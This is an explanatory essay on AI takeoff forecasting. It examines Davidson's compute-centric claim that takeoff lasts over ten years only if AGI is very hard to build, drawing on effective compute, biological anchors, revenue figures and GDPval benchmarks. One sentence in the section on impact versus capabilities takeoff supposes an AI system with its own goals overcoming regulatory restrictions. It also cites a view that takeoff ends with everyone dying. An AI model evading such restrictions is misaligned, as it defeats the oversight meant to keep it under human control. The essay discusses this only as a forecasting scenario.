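# Does an AI takeoff of more than ten years require AGI to be very hard to develop?

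## The claim and the terms it uses

*AI takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from doing some valuable work to doing nearly all of it, or to having abilities far beyond those of humans. Authors define its start and end differently, which has caused a lot of confusion. They care about its length because it determines how long people have to notice dangers and to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. A short takeoff also makes it more likely that one company or country ends up far ahead of the rest.

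In January 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), released a long study of AI takeoff. He used one of its conclusions as a heading in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*: "Takeoff won't last >10 years unless 100%-AI is very hard to develop." He defined takeoff as the years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work (20%-AI) and AI that could automate all of it (100%-AI). He argued briefly that AI was already improving fast and would probably improve faster once it could do a fifth of cognitive work. Anyone who thinks ten years at that pace would not be enough must therefore think that full automation is far harder to reach than partial automation.

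The conditional is about the length of an interval and leaves open when it begins. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), the study's summary, gave 2043 as the model's median year for full automation, but people who expect it in 2030 and people who expect it in 2090 could both accept the ten-year bound. The interval ends at human level. Davidson separately guessed that the further step to superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically every cognitive task, would take less than a year.

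### The two milestones

Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much of manual work. For example, a plumber who looks at a leak, listens to the pipe and decides on a plan is doing cognitive tasks.

Measuring "20%" of such tasks requires weighting them. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, as a share of everyone's total earnings. An hour of work paid at $200 thus counts ten times as much as an hour paid at $20. Fixing the weights at 2020 keeps the measure the same as the economy changes, but it leaves out tasks that people invent later.

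AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from the engineering work and workflow changes it requires, and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. A system that could handle an insurer's claims only after five years of rebuilding the insurer's software does not count as readily able to handle them.

Davidson also distinguished performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task once one copy can do it well enough, but automating the task also takes enough computing power to run as many copies as are needed to replace the people doing it. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI could automate email only once it could write more than a billion comparable emails a day. In his usage, AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or many.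 100%-AI is AGI plus the computing power to run it everywhere.

Davidson conceded that the choice of 20% was fairly arbitrary. He reasoned that a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. The 20% figure corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to pay for labour.

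### What AI could do and what it does

Both milestones describe what AI *could* do. Davidson called the growth of these abilities *capabilities takeoff*, and the growth of AI's actual effects on the world *impact takeoff*. He guessed that, if people keep AI under control, it would take about three years to get from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, but about ten to get from AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks to AI doing more than 95% of them. Impact takeoff would be slower because workers and firms facing replacement would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over decisions. Impact takeoff could also be faster than capabilities takeoff. In the extreme case, regulation keeps AI's economic effect near zero until an AI system with its own goals overcomes the restrictions.

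New technologies typically take decades to noticeably affect economic growth, as computers and the internet did, which is a good reason to expect a slow impact takeoff. This does not by itself count against the ten-year bound, because the bound concerns capability. It would count against the bound if the same delays slowed the use of AI in AI research and chip-making, but Davidson expected the delays there to be short.

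Takeoff is harder to measure when it is defined by AI capability than by economic output. Statisticians publish output figures every quarter, but Davidson admitted that there is no straightforward way yet to measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. People can therefore disagree about whether takeoff has started.

### Several meanings of "slow"

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the older usage, in which takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. The research group AI Impacts summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days).

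Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy rather than the length of the takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that someone would work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone built AGI itself, and that the slightly worse version would already change the world radically. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year (and likewise over eight years before two). A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, while the doubling that ended in 2019 had taken 19 years. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that fast takeoff is then any takeoff that isn't slow. A takeoff could therefore count as slow even if it lasted only five years, with output doubling over the first four years and again in the fifth.

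So "slow" in this tradition came to mean something closer to "smooth". One complaint about the usage is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. If useful AI arrives early and helps build its successors, a smooth takeoff may reach the end sooner than an abrupt one. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing Davidson's study, compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still too steep to ski. Critics have also objected to the test on other grounds. Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden and lethal takeoff, said in a written debate with Christiano that he had never pictured the fast case as a growth explosion, and that he expected growth of around 5% a year until the moment everyone dies.

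The ambiguity remains. A more recent post at Planned Obsolescence, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, measures takeoff by progress in physical technology. Even the "slow" view there expects the world to go from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. Davidson's ten years are calendar years between two levels of ability, so a longer takeoff would be slow by his measure whatever the shape of the curve.

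### Bio Anchors and effective compute

The framework behind the claim comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, an Open Philanthropy report known as *Bio Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" with 2020 algorithms, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Because nobody knows the answer, she based her guesses on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the amount evolution needed to produce one. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she put 90% of her probability on these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected steady trends towards more efficient algorithms and bigger training runs to estimate when training would reach the required level. The result, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological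 Anchors* reports, was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by the early 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved the 50% date to 2040, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible.

Davidson kept Cotra's structure but replaced the steady trends with growth models in which research spending drives progress. He also let AI short of AGI do part of the research, so he needed to know how far short of AGI that AI was.

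The units need some explaining. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training a large model takes so many that people count them in powers of ten: 1e36 is a 1 followed by 36 zeros. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM. *Effective compute* adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. If the algorithms of 2025 get as much out of one FLOP as those of 2020 got out of ten, then a FLOP spent in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world at a given time,

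effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms.

The *training requirement* for AGI is the effective compute needed to train it. Davidson defines it more exactly as the amount experts in 2020 would need if they had a vast quantity of computing power and two to five years to experiment with it. His median estimate was 1e36 FLOP, one order of magnitude above Cotra's median for transformative AI, because he thought AGI would be harder to develop. The largest training run he knew of in mid-2022 had used about 3e24 FLOP. "Very hard to develop" can therefore be expressed in FLOP, and in his simulations it was difficult to produce takeoffs of more than a decade with a requirement below 1e38 FLOP.

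All this assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI in 2020, and that new ideas only reduce that amount. If AGI depends on an idea that no amount of computation can replace, the training requirement is undefined rather than large.

### Distance divided by speed

The *effective FLOP gap* is the number of OOMs of effective compute between training AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and training AGI. Davidson's best guess was four. The *crossing speed* is how many OOMs the largest training run gains in a year. So, to a first approximation,

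takeoff length = effective FLOP gap ÷ average crossing speed.

It is only an approximation because the gap concerns what AI can do, while Davidson's measure of takeoff also requires enough chips to run all the copies.

Davidson's full report works through an example with a gap of six OOMs. Spending on the largest run grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Effective compute is the product of these three quantities, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs, 110%, provided that the rates are continuously compounded. At that rate, effective compute triples every year, a gain of a little under half an OOM, so six OOMs take about 13 years.

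A takeoff longer than ten years therefore needs a gap of more than ten times the yearly speed. How demanding that is depends entirely on the speed:

| Yearly growth of effective compute | OOMs per year | Gap that takes exactly ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.2 | 2 OOMs |
| 3 times | 0.5 | 5 OOMs |
| 5 times | 0.7 | 7 OOMs |
| 100 times | 2 | 20 OOMs |

Davidson thought that effective training compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, and could grow a hundredfold a year. Ten years of hundredfold annual growth would more than close the gap between the largest training run of 2022 and his median estimate of what AGI requires.

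A wide gap between 20%-AI and AGI does not by itself make AGI very hard to develop. If 20%-AI took little compute to train, AGI could take seven OOMs more and still be fairly easy to develop. Davidson therefore added the premise that the AI of his day was a long way from 20%-AI. He cited its economic impact of less than $100 billion a year, which suggested that it could not readily automate even 1% of tasks. He wanted to put 20%-AI above 1e27 FLOP, and probably above 1e28. If the largest training run starts at 1e28 FLOP and grows by one OOM a year, it reaches 1e38 after ten years. If it grows fivefold a year, it reaches only 1e35, which is below his own median for AGI. So the stronger reading of "very hard" depends on AI speeding up its own development beyond the growth that human investment would bring.

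### Three statements that are hard to hold together

Davidson also gave the argument in a form that needs no simulation. He thought it difficult to maintain all of the following:

- AI systems short of AGI will have huge effects, worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars a year.
- The training requirement for AGI is not extremely large.
- Decades will pass between those systems and AGI.

Suppose AI short of AGI earns tens of trillions of dollars. Davidson put yearly research spending at roughly $100 billion for hardware and $20 billion for AI software, so investors and governments would have an obvious reason to spend many times more. The same AI would also do part of the work of designing chips and algorithms. The extra money and faster research would quickly raise the effective compute in the largest training run. If AGI doesn't require an extreme amount of effective compute, training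 runs would reach the required amount within about ten years. A takeoff lasting decades would therefore require either that AI short of AGI has smaller economic effects or that AGI does need an extreme amount.

The argument is stronger against a takeoff lasting decades than against one lasting, say, twelve years. The bound of about ten years comes from estimated speeds, and a modest error in those estimates would allow a takeoff to exceed it without anything dramatic happening.

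It also starts from AI's effects, whereas the two milestones are defined by what AI is able to do. By definition, 20%-AI could add about $10 trillion a year, but if hardly anyone used it, that revenue would not arrive and AI would help less with research. Davidson partly addressed this with a simplified case in which developers only demonstrate their systems, investors still fund larger training runs, and AI does none of the research. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, takeoff in that case lasted about eight years. That is only slightly under ten, and it depends on the demonstrations impressing investors.

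### A necessary condition, and how sure Davidson was of it

"Unless" makes a very high training requirement necessary for a long takeoff, but not sufficient. Suppose AGI needs 1e40 FLOP and 20%-AI needs 1e39. Both would be extremely expensive to train by 2023 standards, and the wait for either might be very long. But the two requirements are only one order of magnitude apart, so takeoff could be over in a year or two.

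The condition can also fail if effective compute grows slowly. At 0.2 OOMs a year, a gap of three OOMs would take 15 years to cross, and AGI might need no more than 1e31 FLOP. Davidson gave two reasons why progress might slow down: developers cannot keep devoting a larger share of the world's chips to the biggest training run forever, and chip technology may approach its physical limits. But he added that both are more likely to slow progress if 20%-AI is hard to build and arrives late, so slow progress and difficult AGI would tend to occur together. That reply works for limits that developers run into, but not for a slowdown that people choose out of concern about the risks, which could happen however hard AGI is to develop. Davidson mentioned this possibility, but his probabilities don't account for an unusually large effort to slow down.

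Davidson was less confident than the heading suggests. Assuming full automation arrives by 2100, he gave takeoff a median length of three years, with about a one in five chance of lasting more than ten years and a one in ten chance of more than twenty. When he measured takeoff by the share of AI research tasks automated, from 20% to 100%, instead of tasks in the whole economy, he gave a one in five chance of more than 12 years. He reached these figures by adjusting his model's output by eye, partly to allow for delays in gathering data and putting AI to use, and described them as "massively in flux".

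Davidson also estimated that if AGI were easier to develop, with a median training requirement of 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, the probability of a takeoff shorter than ten years would rise from about 80% to about 90%. Reducing the median requirement by a factor of 100,000 therefore halved the probability of a longer takeoff, from about 20% to about 10%. Some of that remaining 10% presumably comes from cases where AGI requires far more than the median. The rest would have to come from low speed or from obstacles outside the model, and to that extent his estimates allow for a long takeoff even if AGI is not very hard to develop.

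## The distance from partial to full automation

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* ranks the effective FLOP gap second, after AGI's training requirement, among the inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. The gap can't be wide if training AGI doesn't take much effective compute.

### How the training requirement limits the gap

Suppose 20%-AI takes 1e28 FLOP to train. If AGI takes 1e31 FLOP, the gap is three OOMs, and training runs that grow by half an OOM a year close it in six years. If AGI takes 1e38 FLOP, the gap is ten OOMs, and closing it takes 20 years at the same rate. If 1e28 FLOP is a lower bound for 20%-AI, these gaps are upper bounds. For example, 20%-AI might need 1e35 FLOP, which would leave a gap of three OOMs even if AGI takes 1e38 FLOP.

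Calculating the limit therefore requires a minimum for 20%-AI. Davidson based his minimum of 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP partly on his impressions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI, and partly on a rough extrapolation. Market research suggested that about every two years, the economic value of AI doubled and the largest training run grew about tenfold. He assumed, probably generously, that the systems of 2022 could automate 1% of cognitive tasks. Going from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, and so a little over four OOMs more compute, which put 20%-AI above 3e28 FLOP. He said he didn't know how reliable the market figures were. They also measure what customers buy, which may be much less than what AI could readily do.

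With a minimum of 1e28 FLOP, his median requirement of 1e36 allows a gap of at most eight OOMs. But he didn't treat the minimum as fixed. When he assumed AGI needs only 1e30 FLOP, he also lowered his estimate for 20%-AI, so the gap shrank by less than six OOMs.

### Evidence from AI systems

Some tasks need far less training compute than others, and benchmarks are one way to estimate how much less. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used the published scores of eight language models of different sizes to project how larger ones would do. In these projections, models passed 90% on the first benchmark with about four or five OOMs less training compute than on the last. Davidson reduced this gap to about three OOMs, because one benchmark closely resembled the models' training task and because newer training methods get more improvement out of each FLOP. He then added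 two OOMs, for a total of five, because researchers pick benchmarks that are suitably challenging for current models, whereas paid work is much more varied. The added two are a guess, and at half an OOM a year they lengthen the takeoff from six years to ten.

He also compared AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned the video game StarCraft II partly by playing against versions of itself, with OpenAI's first GPT model. The two were about the same size, but AlphaStar took around four orders of magnitude more compute to train. If some jobs need systems trained like AlphaStar while others need only a language model of similar size, the gap could be at least that wide. But this comparison covers only two systems, and neither could do much paid work.

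Davidson also considered how quickly AI improves within a single domain. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. He guessed that a language model able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do them all. That is five orders of magnitude more effective compute, or about four with the newer training methods. He based this guess on using the two models, both far below human level at most work, and he worried that people are worse at noticing differences between systems much less capable than themselves.

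Go gives a smaller figure, based on firmer measurements. An intermediate amateur and the best player in the world are about 2,800 points apart in Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo by roughly 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range took four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. Starting just below professional level, where people begin to earn money from playing, roughly halves the distance. However, Go is a single game, and a program that improves from amateur to champion with ten times the compute may be no better at anything else.

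### Evidence from brains

The human brain performs roughly three times as much computation per second as a chimpanzee's. Davidson allowed perhaps another factor of three for better "software", for a total factor of about ten. An AI model ten times as large also needs about ten times as much data, and therefore 100 times as much training compute. So if the difference between a chimpanzee and a person is enough to get from partial to full automation, the gap is about two orders of magnitude. Counting the computation each brain performs over a lifetime of learning instead gives about one. The same reasoning applied to rats gives four to six. Davidson found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, though he didn't think it crazy that rats bred for the purpose could do a fifth of cognitive tasks.

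He made a similar calculation from differences between people. He estimated from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Enlarging a brain tenfold takes about 24 such steps (1.1^24 ≈ 10), which would add about 110 points. That is the difference between an IQ of 45, which he thought too low to do a fifth of paid cognitive work, and an IQ of 155. Again, a model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two OOMs. The gap drops to half an OOM with a narrower IQ range and the lifetime-learning assumption.

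Davidson called this step "extrapolating heroically". The studies compare people whose brains differ modestly in size, by far less than a factor of ten. A correlation between people also doesn't show that enlarging a brain would by itself raise IQ.

### Long tasks and half-automated jobs

Cotra's *Bio Anchors* introduced *horizon length*, which is roughly how much a model must process before its developers can tell whether a small change to it helped. This may take a second or so for a model that learns to complete sentences, but it might take months of work for one that learns to run a research project. A month is over 100,000 times as long as ten seconds, so training on month-long horizons could need over five OOMs more compute than training on ten-second ones. The gap between 20%-AI and AGI could be that large if short horizons are enough for 20%-AI but AGI needs long ones. Davidson gave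 this argument little weight, because people disagree about whether the concept is useful and he didn't know whether the two kinds of AI would need very different horizons. He gave it more weight when he assumed that AGI needs an enormous amount of compute, since long horizons would be a likely reason for that.

Automating part of a job is difficult in practice, which suggests a narrower gap. An AI system that can write a presentation from a well-formatted plan is of little use if preparing that plan takes a person as long as writing the presentation. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagined an economy with 100 basic tasks, in which each job uses 90 of them and firms can't partly automate a job until AI can do 80 of its 90. If AI masters the basic tasks in random order, it automates almost nothing until it has mastered about 89 of the 100. It then becomes useful in most jobs at about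 the same time, shortly before it can do them entirely.

This effect makes 20%-AI harder to reach but doesn't change the requirement for AGI. The definition of "readily" strengthens the effect, because a task counts only if firms could hand it over to AI within a year. Davidson considered the effect one of the more important pieces of evidence but didn't quantify it.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson scored each piece of evidence from one to five for how much it should count. He gave the limit set by the training requirement a five and the limits of existing AI a three. The rest of his scores were as follows:

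| Evidence | Gap it suggested to him | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in compute between domains | about 5 OOMs, with 8 plausible | 4 |
| Practical difficulty of partial automation | smaller, no figure | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | about 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs, with 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Animal brains | about 3 OOMs, with 1 plausible | 2 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |

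Davidson estimated the gap at about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) and said that neither one nor eight would surprise him. His estimate is two to three OOMs if training AGI takes 1e30 FLOP, and five to six if it takes 1e38 or more. In his simulations, which draw the training requirement and the gap at random from his ranges, the median gap is lower, at 3.3 OOMs, because low requirements rule out wide gaps.

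Doubling the gap between partial and full automation can more than double the time it takes to cross. Davidson estimated that, with human investment alone, crossing two orders of magnitude would take two or three years and crossing four would take eight. Developers can cover roughly the first order of magnitude quickly by moving more of the world's existing chips into a single training run.

Several figures in the table are higher than the calculations behind them. The chimpanzee comparison gave one to two OOMs, which he raised to three, and the IQ calculation gave about one, which he raised to two or three. He made these increases by judgement, for much the same reason he added two OOMs to the benchmark figure. He believed that AI's strengths and weaknesses are much more uneven than a single scale of intelligence allows. Without that belief, his evidence would fit a gap of two or three OOMs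 at least as well as a gap of four.

### Uneven abilities

Someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply two seven-digit numbers in their head, but calculators could do it long before any machine could hold a conversation. If AI has enough advantages like this, it could automate a fifth of cognitive work while remaining far less capable than people overall. Developing AI that can do the rest might then take many more orders of magnitude of compute.

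AI's abilities may be uneven across tasks for many reasons. AI has an advantage in tasks that come with plenty of examples to learn from, have answers that are easier to check than to produce, or reward memorising a lot of information or concentrating without a break. It is at a disadvantage when it has to apply what it learned in a simulation to the physical world, or when a rare mistake can do serious harm. For example, an email assistant is still useful if it gets one draft in 100 badly wrong, but an AI driver with the same error rate would not be.

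*Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills form a landscape and AI's abilities are a rising flood. If the area of land represents the value of the work, the effective FLOP gap is how much further the water must rise to cover the rest of the land once it has covered a fifth. The gap would be wide if the landscape were broad plains with a few high mountains, and narrow if most of the land lay on a plateau, because the water would then cover nearly all of it at once.

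More recent measurements show that AI's ability varies with the length of the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times how long people need for each task and finds how long tasks can get before AI stops succeeding. In February 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that METR's results showed AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was progressing through those that take hours, and had nearly reached those that take a day. If this pattern holds across the economy, AI will be able to do jobs made of short tasks well before jobs that require months of sustained work.

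Whether the difference is five OOMs is less clear. Alexander argued that AGI is unlikely to need a horizon of years, because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces and staff often leave before a project ends. He also cited a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI could seriously speed up its own development with a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. Suppose AI that can handle one-hour tasks could automate a fifth of cognitive work, and the rest requires horizons of up to three months, or about 500 working hours. Even if training compute grows in proportion to the horizon, the gap is then under three OOMs, whereas Davidson got more than five because he started at ten seconds.

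METR's measure also differs from Cotra's. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon length is how long training takes to give the model useful feedback. A model may learn to do day-long tasks from much shorter exercises, so longer tasks may need less extra compute than her method implies.

Unevenness also makes the gap harder to measure in effective compute. Alexander reports that later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten, with faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Effective compute assumes that better algorithms multiply the value of a FLOP by the same amount on every task. If they help most with the tasks AI can't yet do, a gap measured with 2020 algorithms overstates the remaining distance.

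### Hard AGI with a short takeoff

The length of takeoff also depends on when 20%-AI appears, because a high training requirement for AGI doesn't guarantee a wide gap between the two. Suppose AGI needs 1e38 FLOP and the largest training run grows tenfold a year from 1e28 FLOP, reaching 1e38 in ten years. Takeoff lasts all ten years if 20%-AI takes 1e28 FLOP, but only one year if it takes 1e37, since AI can't automate even a fifth of cognitive work for the first nine. In practice, the wait would probably be longer in the second case, because AI would have done less of the research along the way.

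This could happen if most jobs depend on the same missing ability. For example, if AI couldn't stay reliable over several weeks of work, it might be little use in most professions. Once it could, it might soon be able to do nearly all of them. Davidson's example of the 100 basic tasks has the same result, but there partial automation is held back because work is hard to rearrange.

His own estimates fall between these extremes. When he raised the assumed requirement by eight OOMs, from 1e30 to 1e38 FLOP, his best guess for the gap grew by only about three. The other five OOMs come before 20%-AI, so on his numbers most of the extra difficulty of AGI delays the start of takeoff and a smaller part lengthens it. Crossing even the wider gap of five to six OOMs would take more than ten years only if effective compute grew by less than about 0.5 or 0.6 OOMs a year. A requirement of 1e38 FLOP therefore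 leads to a long takeoff only if growth is that slow or the gap is wider than he expected.

People who expect a slow takeoff can reply that a wide gap between partial and full automation would itself be evidence that AGI is very hard to develop. Suppose 20%-AI appears at 1e29 FLOP, and training runs seven OOMs larger still don't produce AGI. AGI must then require more than 1e36 FLOP, whatever anyone had estimated beforehand. Someone who already believes that AI's abilities are extremely uneven can therefore accept Davidson's conditional and conclude that AGI is very hard to develop.

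This reply is sound and does not refute the conditional. But it means the conditional counts against a long takeoff only if there is separate evidence that AGI is not very hard to develop. In Davidson's framework, that evidence came mostly from biology.

### Where the training requirement came from

Davidson's median of 1e36 FLOP is based on Cotra's, so it is only as reliable as her estimate. Cotra started with the computation a human brain performs and adjusted for how much less efficient AI might be. She then estimated how much training a model of that size would need for horizons ranging from seconds to years, and averaged these results with her other anchors, such as the one based on evolution. Davidson's alternative median of 1e31 FLOP is closer to what Cotra's method gives for short horizons.

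Forecasters had tried comparisons with the brain before, with mixed results. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same general approach and both expected AGI in the late 2020s. Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's version, partly because he saw no reason to trust the anchors and partly because he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant.

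David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem in a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422* on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra had estimated that AI would be about 2.5 OOMs less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparing artificial machines with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020 and would have produced a similar estimate 20 years earlier or later. But the training requirement is supposed to describe 2020 algorithms. Even at the slow rate of progress Cotra assumed, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years, algorithms improve by about 2.4 OOMs in 20 years. Her adjustment could therefore be wrong by roughly its own size because it wasn't tied to a date.

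In his retrospective, Alexander was less critical of the anchors. He concluded that the main error in Cotra's forecast was her estimate of algorithmic progress, which affects how fast AI covers the distance. In hindsight, he thought the most plausible anchor for the requirement was a model with the computing power of a human brain and a horizon of hours to days. That anchor is close to Cotra's overall average, and discarding the others barely changes her forecast. He acknowledged that this might have been luck.

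The test is also limited, because nobody had built AGI when he was writing, and failures to produce AGI can rule out only the requirements that training runs have already exceeded. Alexander gives about 1e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 and cites an estimate, based on data from Epoch AI, that effective compute has since grown almost elevenfold a year. If that rate held for six years, the largest runs of 2026 used around 1e29 effective FLOP, about two orders of magnitude short of Davidson's lower median and seven short of his main one.

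These figures allow an estimate of the requirement for AGI that doesn't use biology. If 20%-AI takes about 1e29 FLOP, which is itself in dispute, a gap of four OOMs puts the requirement at 1e33, a thousand times lower than Davidson's median. A gap of eight OOMs would put it at 1e37. The estimate can't serve as independent evidence against a wide gap, because it assumes a gap.

Alexander's point that the extreme anchors cancel out is more reassuring about the date of AGI, which depends mainly on the middle of the range, than about the length of takeoff. Davidson's threshold of 1e38 FLOP for a takeoff of more than a decade is roughly Cotra's conservative figure for long-horizon training, so the chance of a long takeoff depends heavily on the top of her range, where the anchors are hardest to defend. If AGI needs horizons of a month rather than a year, the long-horizon figure falls by about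 a factor of ten, to 1e37. That makes a takeoff of more than ten years less likely, but the change is small relative to the uncertainty in the estimate.

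## Has AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive work arrived?

Suppose AI can automate all cognitive work by the end of 2038. Takeoff lasts 12 years if AI could already automate a fifth of that work at the end of 2026, but only four if it reaches a fifth at the end of 2034. So two people could agree about everything that happens up to 2038 and still disagree about whether takeoff was long, because they disagree about when AI could first automate a fifth of the work.

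If the largest training runs of 2026, at around 1e29 effective FLOP, have already produced AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive work, then the gap between that AI and AGI is also larger than Davidson expected. His median requirement for AGI is seven orders of magnitude above those runs, and he expected a gap of four.

### What revenue implies

Davidson estimated that a fifth of cognitive work is worth about $10 trillion a year, though he thought this was a little high because many tasks include some physical work. By that estimate, 1% of cognitive work is worth $500 billion a year, well above the 2023 AI market of at most $100 billion.

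Revenue has grown a lot since then. Anthropic's was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to figures from its stock-market filing reported in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, but this figure is less certain because it comes from unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Together the two companies take in about $131 billion a year, or 0.26% of what Davidson assumed the world pays for labour.

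These figures are annualised, which typically means multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI combines active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage. Actual sales are lower. In the three months to September, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, and four such quarters would come to $108 billion. The OpenAI figure again comes from an unnamed source, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so any sum of the two is rough.

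Adding other developers' revenue doesn't change the conclusion much. Google Cloud's revenue for the same quarter was $30.7 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Much of that has nothing to do with AI, and some of it comes from Anthropic's payments for computing. Even counting all of it would bring the total to only about $250 billion a year, half of what Davidson's yardstick requires for 1%.

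The trouble with this yardstick is that it compares the price of AI with the price of the labour it replaces. If a company pays an AI developer $5 for work that used to cost $100, only the $5 appears as revenue. How much work $131 billion represents depends on that ratio:

| Price of AI per dollar of labour replaced | Labour replaced per year | Share of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $131 billion | 0.3% |
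| 10 cents | $1.3 trillion | 2.6% |
| 5 cents | $2.6 trillion | 5% |
| 1.3 cents | $10 trillion | 20% |

AI's value probably exceeds its price. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and OpenAI has been cutting prices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to Americans than they paid for it. Adding this to the two companies' revenue gives about $300 billion, or 0.6%. But revenue overstates how much labour AI replaces when people use it for entertainment or for work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

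The bottom row of the table can't describe what AI does today. If AI were already replacing a fifth of paid cognitive work, employment figures would show it. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of just over 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The US workforce alone numbers more than 160 million. Companies can automate work without dismissing anyone, but they could hardly automate a fifth of paid cognitive work without anyone noticing.

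Revenue also lags behind capability. Davidson's definition of "readily" allows organisations up to a year to adapt their work, and they have had only a few months with the newest models. Next year's revenue would therefore be a better guide to what current models could do. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, a rate that would multiply it by 4.7 over a year. If both companies grew that fast, their combined revenue would reach about $610 billion, a little over 1% by Davidson's measure. That probably overstates what current models could do, because OpenAI's sales have stalled and part of next year's revenue will come from models that don't exist yet.

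With its default settings, the simulation that Davidson and Epoch AI built doesn't reach AI that could automate even 1% of cognitive work until about 2029, so reaching that level now would be earlier than the simulation projects.

### Tests on professional work

Researchers can also test AI on the work itself instead of looking at money. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this in *GDPval*, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Each task requires something a professional would hand over, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and records a win, a tie or a loss for the model.

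Patwardhan and colleagues found that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of experts and improving at a roughly steady rate. More recent scores are higher but harder to interpret. The top score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard, which uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, is 79.9%. A model with that score could have won about four times in five, or won less often and tied on many of the rest.

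Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings instead. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating is fixed at 1,600. On the usual Elo scale, that 266-point gap means Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons between the two. The ratings don't show how often either model would beat a person.

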